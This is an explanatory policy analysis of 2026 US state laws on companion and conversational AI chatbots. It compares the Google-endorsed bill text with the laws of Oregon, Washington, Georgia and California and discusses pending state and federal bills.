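Google publicly supported four of these bills, and three became law, in Nebraska, Idaho and Hawaii. Only Nebraska and Idaho enacted something close to the text that Google had endorsed in all four states, because Hawaii's legislators replaced the shared definition of a conversational AI service with a definition of AI companions before their bill became law.

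Nebraska's legislature passed LB 525 by 49 votes to 0. Sources disagree on which day in April the governor signed it. The unanimous vote does not necessarily mean that every senator supported the chatbot rules, because the final vote was on a combined bill and senators could not reject one part of it. The rules had met little opposition earlier, however, as nobody spoke against LB 1185 at its hearing.

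Tobey and colleagues group Iowa's law with those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho and Nebraska because all five apply to chatbots that simulate "human conversation and interaction". FPF found that Iowa's law also has the exemption for a narrow and discrete purpose that appears in Idaho's and Nebraska's. Some or all of the shared text therefore reached at least one state where Google has no documented role. Iowa's legislators could have copied it from a neighbour, as Nebraska's bill had been public since January.

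The laws of Oregon, Washington and Georgia differ from the shared text in ways that matter to users in a crisis or to children:

- Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what a chatbot should do when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number.
- Washington requires operators to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states have this rule only for minors.
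- Georgia requires operators to estimate users' ages, as Colorado does, but only when that is proportionate to the risk that users could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

CBS News journalists found that they could close Character.AI's crisis message and carry on. Oregon's rule addresses this weakness by requiring operators to plan for what follows the crisis message as well. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation, but Tobey and colleagues found that only Oregon ties the response to clinical expertise, while Hawaii refers more loosely to "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

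Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits, which Nebraska and Hawaii rule out. This difference fits the critics' claim that Google supported weaker bills. But Google's silence on Oregon's and Washington's bills is not evidence that it opposed them. It may have worked on them through trade associations or not at all.

### California's 2026 bills

California went further than most of these states with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed. It requires operators that do not determine users' ages to give everyone the protections for children. It is not clear whether AB 2023, the parallel bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, also became law. If the two texts remained aligned, this makes little practical difference, because operators must follow SB 1119 anyway.

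OpenAI announced its support for SB 1119 on 31 August 2026, ten days before Newsom signed it. The company was by then the main defendant in lawsuits over chatbots, and a law that also bound its competitors would reduce the competitive disadvantage of adding limits for children. It had also worked with Common Sense Media on a ballot initiative to protect users under 18, so its support was not a complete change of position. Because the endorsement came so late, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had influenced the text.

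Google has no documented position on SB 1119 or AB 2023. It supported AB 1043, the device law whose age signal operators can use under SB 1119, but that does not imply support for SB 1119's time limits and memory restrictions.

### Bills still pending

More state laws may follow. FPF reported in July that New York's legislature had passed another chatbot bill, S 9051, and that it was awaiting the governor's decision. That bill also refers to emotional dependence. Advocates have had less success with stricter bills. Seven states had considered the People-First model bill by July, according to EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), and members of Congress had just introduced a federal version.

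The Colorado opponent's essay recommended a different federal bill, the GUARD Act, as a blueprint. The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously advanced the bill by early May, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). MultiState noted that the act could set national standards for companion chatbots and might override the state laws. If it did, the federal standard could matter more than Colorado's dispute over feasibility.
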